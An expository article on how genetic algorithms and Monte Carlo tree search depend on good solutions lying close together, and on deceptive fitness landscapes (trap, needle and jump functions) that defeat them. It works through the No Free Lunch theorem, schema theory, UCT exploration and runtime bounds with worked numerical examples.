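# Smoothness assumptions in genetic algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search, and the deceptive problems that defeat them

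## Search by sampling, fitness landscapes and the meaning of deception

Genetic algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search look for good solutions to problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better of them, as in biological evolution. Monte Carlo tree search plans a sequence of decisions, such as moves in a board game, by trying many sample continuations and returning most often to the moves that have done well. Both methods sample a tiny fraction of the possibilities and spend most of their effort near those that scored well. This makes sense only under the smoothness assumption that candidates close to each other have similar scores, so good solutions lie near other good solutions. Researchers call a problem deceptive when it violates this assumption so badly that the sampled scores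 lead the search away from the best solution.

### Problems too large to enumerate

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move is forward, backward, left or right, which takes two bits to encode, so a route is a string of 200 bits. It is easy to score one route by letting the robot follow it and measuring how far from the exit it stops, but there are 2^200 routes, or about 10^60, which is far too many to score them all. Even much shorter strings can have too many possibilities to check. Mitchell also describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod encoded strategies for a repeated two-player game as strings of 70 bits. A computer that scored a billion of those strategies every second would need about 37,000 years to score them all.

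Random search, the crudest method, draws a candidate at random, scores it, keeps the best so far, and repeats. Suppose the candidates are strings of 20 bits and exactly one of them is the optimum. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings, so random search needs about a million draws on average to find the optimum, or about half that if it never draws the same string twice.

Random search chooses each point without using the scores of earlier ones. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, points out that any other method has some bias about where to look. Any speedup over random search comes from this bias, but the bias can also make the method slower, so the million draws are a useful baseline.

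### Landscapes, neighbours and encodings

We can't say when a bias helps without defining which candidates are close together. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the usual picture, the fitness landscape, in 1932, and computer scientists have since made it exact. *Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes Invariant to Rank, Translation* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2026) defines a landscape as the set of all candidates, a score (the "fitness") for each, and a rule that says which candidates are neighbours. Bit strings are usually called neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A string of 20 bits then has 20 neighbours, and the greatest distance between any two such strings is 20 steps.

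The rule that defines neighbours depends on the kind of candidate. For a delivery round with ten stops, the candidates are the 3,628,800 orders in which the van can visit them. A natural step is to swap two stops, which gives each order 45 neighbours.

A local optimum is a candidate that scores better than all its neighbours, though it may not be the best overall. A two-bit example shows the difference. Suppose 11 scores best, 00 second best, and 01 and 10 worse than either. A hill climber, a program that moves to a better neighbour until it has none, gets stuck if it starts at 00, because both neighbours are worse. A climber that checks both neighbours and takes the better one will step from 01 or 10 to 11, so it succeeds from three of the four starting points. A climber that takes the first improvement it finds will move from 01 or 10 to 00 half the time, which lowers its overall success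 rate to 50%. This is the "minimal deceptive problem" that David Goldberg described in 1987, and the two success rates come from Liefooghe and Verel's catalogue of every possible landscape on one, two and three bits.

A fitness landscape depends on the encoding and the choice of step as well as on the problem. In Mitchell's robot code, 10 means forward, 00 backward, 11 right and 01 left. Flipping one bit can turn "forward" into "backward" or "right", but turning it into "left" takes two flips. Left is farther from forward than right is only because of the code. The same happens with ordinary binary numbers. The numbers 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) are adjacent but differ in all four bits. The choice of step matters as much as the code, and *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) gives an example of one problem with different landscapes under two neighbourhood rules. In *Evolutionary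 Optimization*, a long catalogue of what goes wrong in evolutionary search, Weise, Chiong and Tang (2012) conclude that a poor encoding can itself make a problem deceptive, and that a better one can sometimes remove the deception.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. The version in Whitley's tutorial starts from a population of random bit strings and repeats three operations. A small case shows all of them. Let the score be the number of ones, and let the population be these four strings:

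| String | Score | Score divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| 11100100 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 00011101 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10010100 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 01000000 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first step, selection, copies each string in proportion to its score relative to the population average, which here is 3. Under one common scheme, a string with a ratio of 1.33 is guaranteed one copy and has a one-in-three chance of a second, while the last string has only a one-in-three chance of being copied.

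Crossover then pairs up the survivors and swaps their tails. If the algorithm pairs the two best strings and cuts both after the third position, 111|00100 and 000|11101 become 11111101 and 00000100. Crossover only rearranges the parents' eight ones, but the first child now has seven of them, more than either parent, and the second has one.

Mutation comes last and flips each bit with a small probability, typically below 1%. If it flips the remaining zero in 11111101, the algorithm has found the optimum. Otherwise, the new strings replace the old ones and the cycle repeats. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more.

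A population with crossover is hard to analyse mathematically, so theorists often study the simpler (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one parent, makes one child by mutation without crossover, and replaces the parent if the child scores at least as well. The usual mutation rate is 1/n for a string of n bits, which flips one bit on average. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) notes that, unlike plain hill climbing, the algorithm can jump out of a local optimum because several bits can flip at once.

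Such jumps are rare, though. With 20 bits, the chance that a child differs from its parent in only one particular bit is about 1 in 53, and the chance that it differs in only three particular bits is about 1 in 19,000. The mutation rate determines how strongly the algorithm relies on closeness. At a rate of one half, every child is a fresh random string, so the method becomes random search.

### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

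Tree search works on decisions made in sequence. The current position is the root of a tree, and each possible move is a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. Whitley repeats a textbook estimate that chess has 16 reasonable options at each of 100 moves, or 2^400 lines of play. No program can build the whole tree, so Monte Carlo tree search builds a small part of it, one position at a time.

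*A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) divides each round of the search into four steps. In selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree it has built, choosing one branch at each position, until it reaches a position with an untried move. In expansion, it adds the position after one such move to the tree. In simulation, it plays on from there to the end of the game, in the simplest version with uniformly random moves, and records the result. This simulated continuation is called a rollout. In backpropagation, it uses the result to update the average reward of every position on the path and adds one to each position's visit count. When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits or, in some versions, the highest average reward.

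Everything turns on how the program chooses branches during selection. The standard rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may abandon the best machine after an unlucky start, and one who keeps testing all of them wastes money on bad ones. UCT balances the two by choosing the branch with the highest value of

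X + √(2 ln N / n)

Here X is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of all simulations that went through the branch. N is the number of visits to the position where the program is choosing, n is the number of visits to the branch, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus that shrinks each time the program visits the branch and grows slowly as it visits other branches. An unvisited branch has infinite value, so the program tries every move once before repeating any.

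Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 80 through branch A with an average reward of 0.6 and 20 through branch B with an average of 0.4. The bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, which gives totals of 0.94 and 1.08, so the program tries B despite its worse record. If B keeps averaging 0.4, about a dozen more visits bring its total below A's, and the program returns to A. In practice, programmers multiply the bonus by a constant tuned to the problem, and a larger constant means more exploring.

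In games with an opponent, the program reverses the sign of the rewards at positions where the opponent moves, so that the search favors moves there that are good for the opponent. Rollouts are optional. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) explain in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the estimate for a new position can come instead from a hand-written scoring rule or a trained neural network.

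UCT also depends on closeness, though closeness is less visible in a tree than among bit strings. Two lines of play are close when they share their opening moves, and UCT scores a branch by averaging the rewards of all sampled lines that begin with it. If one of 50 sampled lines below a branch wins and the rest lose, the branch has an average of 0.02 and UCT will rarely sample it.

### Three shapes that are easy to confuse

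People use "deceptive", "needle in a haystack" and "isolated optimum" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. The table shows how they differ, using strings of 20 bits. In each row, the score depends only on how many ones the string contains, and the string of all ones is the optimum.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope away | 19 | 18 | 17 | … | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
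| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring of poor neighbours | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 18 | 19 | 0 | 20 |

A string with 19 ones, right next to the optimum, scores 0 in every row. The rest of the landscape differs between rows, and this changes the problem's difficulty enormously.

In a trap function, the scores slope away from the goal, so every improvement takes the search farther from it. On a 20-bit trap, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm will almost always end up at the string of all zeros. From there, only a child with all 20 bits flipped scores better, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^26, compared with one in a million for a single random draw. Weise and colleagues reserve "deceptive" for cases like this, where a greedy local search would head away from every global optimum across large parts of the search space. They add that deception doesn't affect random sampling or plain enumeration,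 because neither uses the scores to decide where to look.

A flat landscape gives a search no information until it lands on the optimum by luck, but it doesn't mislead the search either. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that when the optimum could be anywhere among S candidates, the best possible method needs (S + 1)/2 evaluations on average, and that random sampling without repetition achieves this. For 20 bits, that is about 524,000 evaluations. A more sophisticated method can't improve on this average, but it does no worse as long as it avoids evaluating the same strings repeatedly.

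With a ring of poor neighbours around the goal, scores rise until the search reaches 18 ones, then drop just before the goal. Theorists call functions with this pattern jump functions. The algorithm has to flip the last two zeros together, which happens in about one child in 1,000. That is still far better than random drawing, but the advantage shrinks as the ring widens. If the climb stopped at 15 ones and the search had to flip five bits at once, the chance would be about one in 7 million per child, and random search would do better.

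Such rings arise naturally in problems with strict constraints. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes acceptable solutions as islands in a space of unacceptable ones. Video game levels can also have these rings when the best route runs among many fatal ones, an arrangement called a smoothness trap.

The word "deceptive" has no settled meaning. Liefooghe and Verel apply it to any landscape with a local optimum that is not the global one, which would include the ring as well as the slope. The stricter sense seems more useful, since most interesting problems have some inferior local optima and evolutionary algorithms often get past them. Neither sense implies intent. A trap function is a fixed rule for scoring strings, and whether it is deceptive depends on the steps a search can take. If the (1+1) algorithm could also flip every bit at once, it could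 get from the string of all zeros to the optimum in one step.

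## Why these methods need good solutions to lie close together

By the No Free Lunch theorem, the gains and losses from searching near good candidates cancel exactly over all possible landscapes. Genetic algorithms and tree search must therefore assume something about the problem to beat random search.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered methods for searching a finite set of candidates with finitely many possible scores. These methods evaluate candidates one at a time and can use every score so far to choose the next candidate, but they have no other information about the scores. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two such methods, including random search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. This holds for any number of evaluations and any measure of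 performance based on the scores seen.

A small example shows the cancellation. If each of the four two-bit strings scores either 0 or 1, there are 2^4 = 16 possible landscapes. Two search rules each evaluate two strings, starting with 00. The "stay if good" rule next tries the neighbour 01 if 00 scored 1, and the opposite corner 11 if 00 scored 0. The "leave if good" rule does the reverse. Each row below covers two landscapes because neither rule evaluates 10, which could score 0 or 1.

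| Score of 00 | Score of 01 | Score of 11 | Ones found, stay if good | Ones found, leave if good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both columns add up to 8, so each rule finds an average of one 1 per landscape. "Stay if good" does better only on landscapes where 00 scores the same as its neighbour and differently from the far corner. There are equally many landscapes where 00 matches the far corner and differs from its neighbour, and these are the only ones where "Leave if good" does better.

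McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, relays Joseph Culberson's explanation that picking one of all possible landscapes at random is the same as tossing a coin for each string's score when the search first evaluates it. Earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, so no rule for choosing the next string can help.

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) states the result without probabilities. For any methods A and B and any landscape, there is another landscape on which B gets the same scores, in the same order, as A got on the original. If A is a program designed to walk downhill and B is an ordinary hill climber, then for every landscape there is another on which the hill climber does just as badly as A did on the first.

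### Which sets of landscapes the theorem covers

Nobody needs to solve all possible landscapes, so it matters whether the theorem also covers smaller sets. According to a later version, the sharpened theorem, all methods perform equally well on a set of equally likely landscapes if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a landscape in the set. Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with the same 16 landscapes in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The four that contain a single 1 form a closed set, because moving the 1 to another string gives another of the four.

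Removing just two of the 16 landscapes breaks the tie. These two are checkerboards, in which every string scores differently from both its neighbours. Over the remaining 14, "stay if good" finds 15 ones and "leave if good" finds 13. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared all 24 fixed orders of visiting four points. The orders' results on the full set of 16 were consistent with the theorem, but stable differences between them appeared after Sroka recombined the landscapes by adding and subtracting them.

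Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a short proof that connects the theorem to smoothness. Suppose that in every landscape of some set, neighbours differ by less than the widest gap between best and worst score in any one landscape of the set. Shuffling the scores of the landscape with that widest gap can make its best and worst candidates neighbours. The shuffled landscape breaks the limit, so it isn't in the set, and the set isn't closed under shuffling. The No Free Lunch theorem requires that closure, so it doesn't apply to any set with such a limit on steepness. One method can then beat another, but the limit doesn't determine which method wins.

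Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets we can form from the 16 landscapes are closed, and the fraction shrinks extremely fast for larger problems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody picks practical problems at random from all possible sets, and as McDermott notes, any particular set is improbable if we pick that way. The steepness argument is better because it rests on a property we can check.

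In the most general version of the theorem, some landscapes can be more likely than others, but methods tie if and only if every landscape is exactly as likely as each of its shuffles. Applying the theorem to delivery rounds therefore means assuming that a table of route lengths is no more likely than the same lengths scattered over the routes at random.

McDermott informally sorts landscapes into three types: a few "nice" ones whose scores give good hints, a few deceptive ones whose scores give misleading hints, and an enormous majority with no structure at all. Under the theorem, a method could still do well on every problem people care about, from delivery routes to circuit design, and do badly only on landscapes that nobody will ever want to solve. McDermott thinks general-purpose methods such as genetic algorithms are already specialised in this way, because researchers kept the ones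 that worked. That seems right, but it is a claim about the problems people happen to have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

In their no-free-lunch theorem, Wolpert and Macready count only evaluations of new candidates. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem does not cover methods that revisit candidates, as genetic algorithms can. Revisiting only wastes time, and with 20 bits and the usual mutation rate, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm produces an exact copy of the parent 36% of the time. Averaged over all landscapes, the algorithm is therefore worse than random search without repetition, unless it stores old scores and looks them up.

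### Mutation and the neighbours of a good parent

Wallace and Aleti (2020) point out in *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* that if neighbours' scores are independent of the parent's score, a local move is no better than a random draw. Mutation helps only if the neighbours of a good parent are better than random strings.

The parent does have to be good. Let the score be the number of ones in a string of 20 bits, which is as smooth a landscape as one could ask for:

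| Ones in the parent | Chance that flipping one random bit improves it | Chance that a random string is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 41% |
| 15 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.0001% |

Staying close to a poor parent is a disadvantage. Wallace and Aleti note that local moves can't have the advantage at every score when neighbourhood is symmetric, because any step that improves the score worsens it when reversed.

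Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, proved that a random neighbour is more likely to be an improvement than a random candidate under roughly these conditions:

- The parent is already good enough that better scores are progressively rarer.
- Neighbours are more likely than random candidates to score close to the parent, and this excess shrinks as the difference in score grows.
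- Among neighbours that differ from the parent by a given amount, the better ones are at least as common as the overall frequencies of those scores would suggest.
- Not too many neighbours have exactly the parent's score.

These conditions plausibly hold when a problem's score is a sum of many small terms. The length of a round trip is the sum of the distances between consecutive stops, and the standard local move replaces only two of those distances, however many stops there are. In a satisfiability problem, the score counts how many logical clauses an assignment of true and false values violates. With 100 variables and three variables per clause, flipping one variable can affect only about 3% of the clauses.

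The advantage can be very large. One of Wallace's examples has 50 variables and 100 clauses of two variables each, and every variable appears in four clauses. A random assignment violates about 25 clauses, and the chance that it violates fewer than ten is about 1 in 23,000. Now take an assignment that violates exactly ten and flip one variable. If we treat its four clauses as independent, each is violated with a chance of 0.1, in which case the flip repairs it. Otherwise the flip breaks it with a chance of one third. The chance of a net improvement is then about 13%, some 3,000 times the chance from a random draw. (Wallace gives 76%, which must be a mistake. The flip can't help unless at least one of the four clauses is violated, and the chance of that is only 34%.)

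Wallace's theorem is about finding the next improvement, not reaching the optimum. On the 20-bit trap function, the score rises as ones are removed, except that the string of all ones scores highest. Flipping one random bit of a string with five ones has a 25% chance of improving it, while a randomly chosen string has a 0.6% chance of scoring better. These odds match those for a string with 15 ones in the table above, but here every improving flip leads away from the optimum. A landscape can therefore be deceptive even when neighbours score alike almost everywhere.

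### Crossover: a theorem and a hypothesis

Crossover can produce a child that differs from both parents in many bits, so it needs another notion of closeness. Holland used the schema, a pattern that fixes some positions of a string and leaves the others free. The order of a schema is the number of fixed positions, and its defining length is the distance from the first fixed position to the last. The schema 1\*\*\*\*1\*\* has order 2 and defining length 5.

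Holland's schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many copies of a schema to expect in the next generation, for a genetic algorithm that copies strings in proportion to their scores and cuts them at one point:

expected copies ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1) − o × p)

Here m is the number of strings that match the schema now, f is their average score, and F is the average score of the whole population. The bracket subtracts the damage. A crossover, which happens with probability c, can break the schema only if the cut falls within its defining length d, out of L − 1 possible cuts. A mutation, with probability p per bit, breaks it only at one of its o fixed positions. (This last term is an approximation for small p.)

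Consider again the population 11100100, 00011101, 10010100 and 01000000, scored by the number of ones. The first and third strings match both 1\*\*\*\*1\*\*, which has a defining length of 5, and \*\*\*\*\*1\*0, which has a defining length of 2. These two strings have an average score of 3.5, against 3 for the population, so selection alone would turn two copies of each schema into an average of 2.33. With a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.01, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 1.82 copies of the short schema and 1.12 of the long one. Both figures are below the current two copies. The theorem guarantees growth only when a schema's score advantage outweighs the expected damage from crossover and mutation.

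The inequality is only a lower bound because it leaves out copies that crossover and mutation create from strings that didn't match before. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* derives an exact equation that includes them. But even an exact count for the next generation doesn't show whether the algorithm will find good solutions, because the theorem holds on every landscape, including the ones where genetic algorithms fail. On the 20-bit trap, strings that begin with 0 score 10.5 on average and strings that begin with 1 score 9.5, so the same inequality favors the wrong bit in every position.

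The building-block hypothesis is a separate, unproven claim. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) defines a building block as a short schema of low order with an above-average score, and states the hypothesis as "Good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions." According to the paper, this version is vague enough that it could be true on some readings. Critics often attack a much stronger version under the same name. That version predicts that when several schemata compete for the same positions, the population will converge on the one with the best average score over all strings.

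The building block hypothesis is in tension with the schema theorem, because combining two short building blocks produces a longer schema of higher order, and the theorem's inequality offers less protection to long schemata than to short ones. *A natural approach to studying schema processing* (2017) cites "The building block fallacy", which argues that the two contradict each other. The theorem is no evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't strictly contradict it, since a lower limit on survival doesn't rule out that long schemata survive or that crossover rebuilds them. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) likewise concludes that neither the theorem nor Holland's other analyses fully support the claim that genetic algorithms assemble building blocks efficiently, and that the field treated the hypothesis "more as an assumption".

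*The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) names two requirements that the landscape must meet for the hypothesis to hold. There must be many basic building blocks, and small groups of them must usually reinforce each other when combined and rarely conflict. This is a smoothness assumption for crossover, because it requires that strings sharing a good pattern tend to be good, and that this stays true as the patterns grow.

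### Random rollouts and slowly changing values

In UCT, the average reward of a branch plays the same role as the average score of a schema in a genetic algorithm. Early in the search, the branch's average comes mostly from random rollouts, and it isn't obvious why random play should reveal anything about good play.

James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, answer that the averages don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the moves in the right order. Their simplest example is a walk along a line of positions numbered 0 to N, where each step costs 1 and the walk ends at N. From position s, the best possible total is s − N. Random steps to the left and right give an average total of (N + s + 1)(s − N). With N = 10, the best total from position 5 is −5 and the random average is −80, which is a terrible estimate. But the random average is −68 from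 position 6 and −90 from position 4, so a program that compares the two neighbours will correctly step right. (James and colleagues describe the random average as a linear rescaling of the true value. It is actually quadratic, but it rises with s, and the argument needs no more than that.)

To extend this to other problems, they assume that values change slowly. Let V(s) be the reward that the best play earns from position s. The function V is Lipschitz continuous with constant M if, for every pair of positions s and t,

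|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ M × distance(s, t)

A small M means that nearby positions have similar values. This limit holds without exception, whereas Wallace's condition on neighbours concerns probabilities.

Suppose the game pays only at the end, and move a is better than move b by ε under best play. Let D be the largest distance between any two positions and T the number of endings that the rollouts can reach, each equally likely. At worst, one ending after move a pays the full value of a and the other T − 1 pay less by M × D. The random average for a is then at least its true value minus M × D × (T − 1)/T. The random average for b can't exceed b's true value, because random play doesn't beat the best play. The averages therefore rank a above b whenever

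M < Tε / (D × (T − 1))

This condition is sufficient, but so strict that it will hardly ever apply. The moves a and b lead to positions that are at most D apart and whose values differ by ε, so M must be at least ε / D. With 1,000 endings, the condition allows M to be only 0.1% larger than this minimum.

Random rollouts can rank moves correctly under much weaker conditions. If the endings after move a have rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and those after move b have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average rewards under random play are 0.85 and 0.35. The order is correct even though the bound fails, because endings that follow the same move have similar rewards. James and colleagues base their broader argument on experiments, and the bound is best read as an illustration of why smoothness should help.

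### A safe route and a dangerous one

*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) describes video game levels designed with smoothness traps. In a simplified version of such a level, the player first chooses between a safe route that always gives a reward of 0.1 and a dangerous route with k further two-way choices. One sequence of those choices gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0.

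With best play, the dangerous route earns 1 and the safe route earns 0.1, so the dangerous route is the right move. A random rollout on the dangerous route earns 1/2^k on average, where k is the number of choices. This is 0.125 for k = 3, which still beats the safe route, but only 0.0625 for k = 4. With four or more choices, random rollouts therefore rank the safe route higher.

UCT doesn't abandon the dangerous route completely, because its bonus for rarely visited branches keeps growing. We can work out how often it returns. After 10,000 simulations, let n be the number that took the dangerous route, and suppose none has found the prize. UCT always picks the branch with the higher total of average and bonus, which keeps the two totals nearly equal:

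0.1 + √(2 ln 10,000 / (10,000 − n)) = √(2 ln 10,000 / n)

Since 2 ln 10,000 is 18.42, the solution is n ≈ 877, where both sides equal 0.145. So about 880 simulations explore the dangerous route, and more than 9,100 each collect the same 0.1.

With 877 tries, UCT will probably find the prize when k = 10 but is very unlikely to when k = 20. For k = 10 there are 1,024 sequences. If each try is an independent random draw, the chance of finding the prize is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^877, or 58%. If no try repeats a sequence, the chance is 877/1,024, or 86%. UCT should fall in between, because it spreads its visits evenly over the branches it has built but completes each line at random. For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 sequences, so repeats hardly matter and the chance is 0.08%.

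The next table compares this with 10,000 purely random games, half of which take the dangerous route. The last column shows a genetic algorithm with 100 strings and 100 generations, in which one bit encodes the route and k bits encode the choices. About 50 strings in the first generation take the dangerous route. Nearly all of them score 0, so selection in proportion to score gives them no copies. After that, only mutation can bring the dangerous route back, and at a rate of 1% per bit it does so in about one string per generation. The algorithm therefore tries the dangerous route about 150 times in total.

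| Choices on the dangerous route | UCT finds the prize | Random play finds it | Genetic algorithm finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58–86% | 99% | at most 15% |
| 15 | 3% | 14% | at most 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.5% | at most 0.02% |

Both methods do worse than random play because they use the scores. More computing time helps UCT little. By the same equation, increasing the simulations a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises the number of visits to the dangerous route from 880 to about 2,500. At k = 20 this raises UCT's chance of finding the prize to 0.24%, while a million random games would find it 38% of the time. Doubling the exploration bonus helps somewhat, raising the 880 visits at 10,000 simulations to about 1,900.

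These figures are approximate because the equation treats visit counts as continuous and assumes that UCT has fully balanced the two totals. The equation also describes the search only until it first finds the prize, which doesn't guarantee that the program will choose it. A single win among 880 tries raises the average of the dangerous route to about 0.001, still far below 0.1. UCT will then revisit the winning sequence more often, but if time runs out before the visits shift, the program plays the safe move despite having seen the better one.

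The difficulty comes from how rewards are distributed among the sequences, not from how many sequences there are. Suppose that with k = 20, each correct choice on the dangerous route added 0.05 to the reward, so that the perfect sequence still earned a reward of 1. The number of sequences and the best one would stay the same, but a random rollout would now earn 0.5 on average, and UCT would prefer the dangerous route almost from the start. Rollouts that began with the correct choice would average 0.525 and those that began with the wrong one 0.475, so the averages would favor the correct choice at the next step too.

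## Proofs about genetic algorithms on deceptive functions

Averages can mislead a genetic algorithm just as they mislead UCT about the dangerous route. Researchers first defined deception through such averages and later proved how long particular algorithms take to find the optimum of a deceptive function. On the 20-bit trap function, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes about 10^26 evaluations, while a version that differs only in how it chooses between parent and child should need several hundred.

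### Averages that favor the wrong bits

In his 1987 work on the two-bit problem, Goldberg compared schemata that fix the same positions to different values, such as 0\* and 1\*. A position misleads the search if the schema containing the optimum has the lower average score. When the optimum is 11, at most one position can mislead. If 0\* had a higher average than 1\*, and \*0 a higher average than \*1, adding the two inequalities would give 00 a higher score than 11. A problem in which every position misleads therefore needs at least three bits.

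In the same year, David Ackley introduced the trap function as a test for hill climbers. It has two peaks at opposite corners of the space, with a broad slope up to the lower peak and a narrow one up to the higher. Kalyanmoy Deb and Goldberg connected the two ideas in 1993 by working out when the schema averages in a trap function all favor the lower peak.

One four-bit trap function assigns scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4 to strings with zero, one, two, three and four ones, respectively. Of the eight strings in the schema 0\*\*\*, one has no ones, three have one, three have two and one has three, so their average score is (3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5. The average for 1\*\*\* is (2 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 4) / 8 = 1.125.

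| Positions fixed | Schema with zeros | Average | Schema with ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0\*\*\* | 1.5 | 1\*\*\* | 1.125 |
| 2 | 00\*\* | 2 | 11\*\* | 1.25 |
| 3 | 000\* | 2.5 | 111\* | 2 |
| 4 | 0000 | 3 | 1111 | 4 |

Schemata that mix zeros and ones also have lower averages than the all-zero ones (01\*\* averages 1, for example), and the result is the same whichever positions we fix. A function is deceptive of order k if there are k positions such that every comparison of schemata that fix fewer than k of them favors the wrong values, and only fixing all k reveals the right ones. The four-bit trap is deceptive of order 4.

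With the higher peak at 4, all the averages mislead only if the lower peak exceeds 2.4. If the lower peak were 2 instead of 3, zeros would still have the better average when one or two positions are fixed, but 111\* would average 2, compared with 1.67 for 000\*.

The order of deception can matter far more than the length of the string. On a 20-bit string made up of five separate four-bit traps whose scores are added, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm can escape each trap by flipping its four bits together, which happens in about one child in 364,000. On a single 20-bit trap, it has to flip all 20 bits together. A method that used information about which bits belong together could do better still, and *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes one that tries to learn this during the search.

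### Expected runtimes on trap, needle and jump functions

Schema averages describe the landscape but not how long a search takes. Theorists measure search time by calculating the expected runtime, the average number of candidates an algorithm evaluates before it first finds the optimum. They usually state only its order of growth. For example, a runtime of order n² stays between two constant multiples of n² as the string length n grows. The results below are for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm with the usual mutation rate of 1/n.

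On the trap function, the algorithm soon reaches the string of all zeros and then has to flip all n bits at once to reach the optimum. Each bit flips with probability 1/n, so this takes n^n tries on average, while random search needs only 2^n. No function can be harder for this algorithm, up to a constant factor, because mutation turns any string into any other with a probability of at least 1/n^n.

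The average runtime overstates how hard the trap is, because restarts can shorten the search. *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) points out that the expected runtime can grow exponentially even when short runs succeed reasonably often, in which case restarting solves the problem. One example is TwoMax, which rewards strings for having many ones or many zeros, with a small extra reward for all ones. About half the runs reach all ones quickly, and the other half get stuck at all zeros for so long that the average is again of order n^n. On the trap, short runs almost never succeed, but restarts still help because each one evaluates a fresh random string. Restarting after every 200 evaluations therefore takes at most 200 times as long as random search. For 20 bits, this is about 200 million evaluations instead of 10^26.

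On a needle function, which is flat except for the optimum, the algorithm accepts every child and so follows a random walk. For 20 bits, the standard formula for random walks gives an expected runtime of about 1.7 million evaluations, compared with about a million for random search. Nearly all of the difference comes from children that are exact copies of their parents.

A jump function with gap k gives a string with i ones the score k + i if i is at most n − k or equal to n, and n − i otherwise. Once the algorithm has climbed to n − k ones, a child flips exactly the k remaining zeros with probability

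(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k)

The average wait is therefore of order n^k. With n = 100 and k = 4, the probability of crossing the gap in one evaluation is 10^−8 × 0.99^96, or 1 in 262 million. The climb to 96 ones typically takes well under a thousand evaluations, so the search spends almost all its time at the edge of the gap. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) makes explicit that the wait behaves like repeated independent draws, so individual runs vary widely. One run in ten finishes within 28 million evaluations, and one in ten takes more than 600 million.

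The function has no gap and just counts ones when k = 1, while at k = n the scores slope away from the optimum everywhere, which makes it a trap function. The order n^k therefore covers everything from a mild obstacle to the worst case. For 100 bits there are 10^30 strings, so the algorithm is still far faster than random search at k = 4 but slower at k = 15.

### Flipping more bits at once

A mutation rate of 1/n is conventional, but it is a poor choice for crossing gaps. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) proved in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that, for a mutation rate p, the expected runtime on a jump function with n bits and a gap of size k is close to 1 / (p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)), which is smallest at p = k/n. This higher rate slows the climb to the gap, but the climb takes so little of the total runtime that the slowdown hardly matters.

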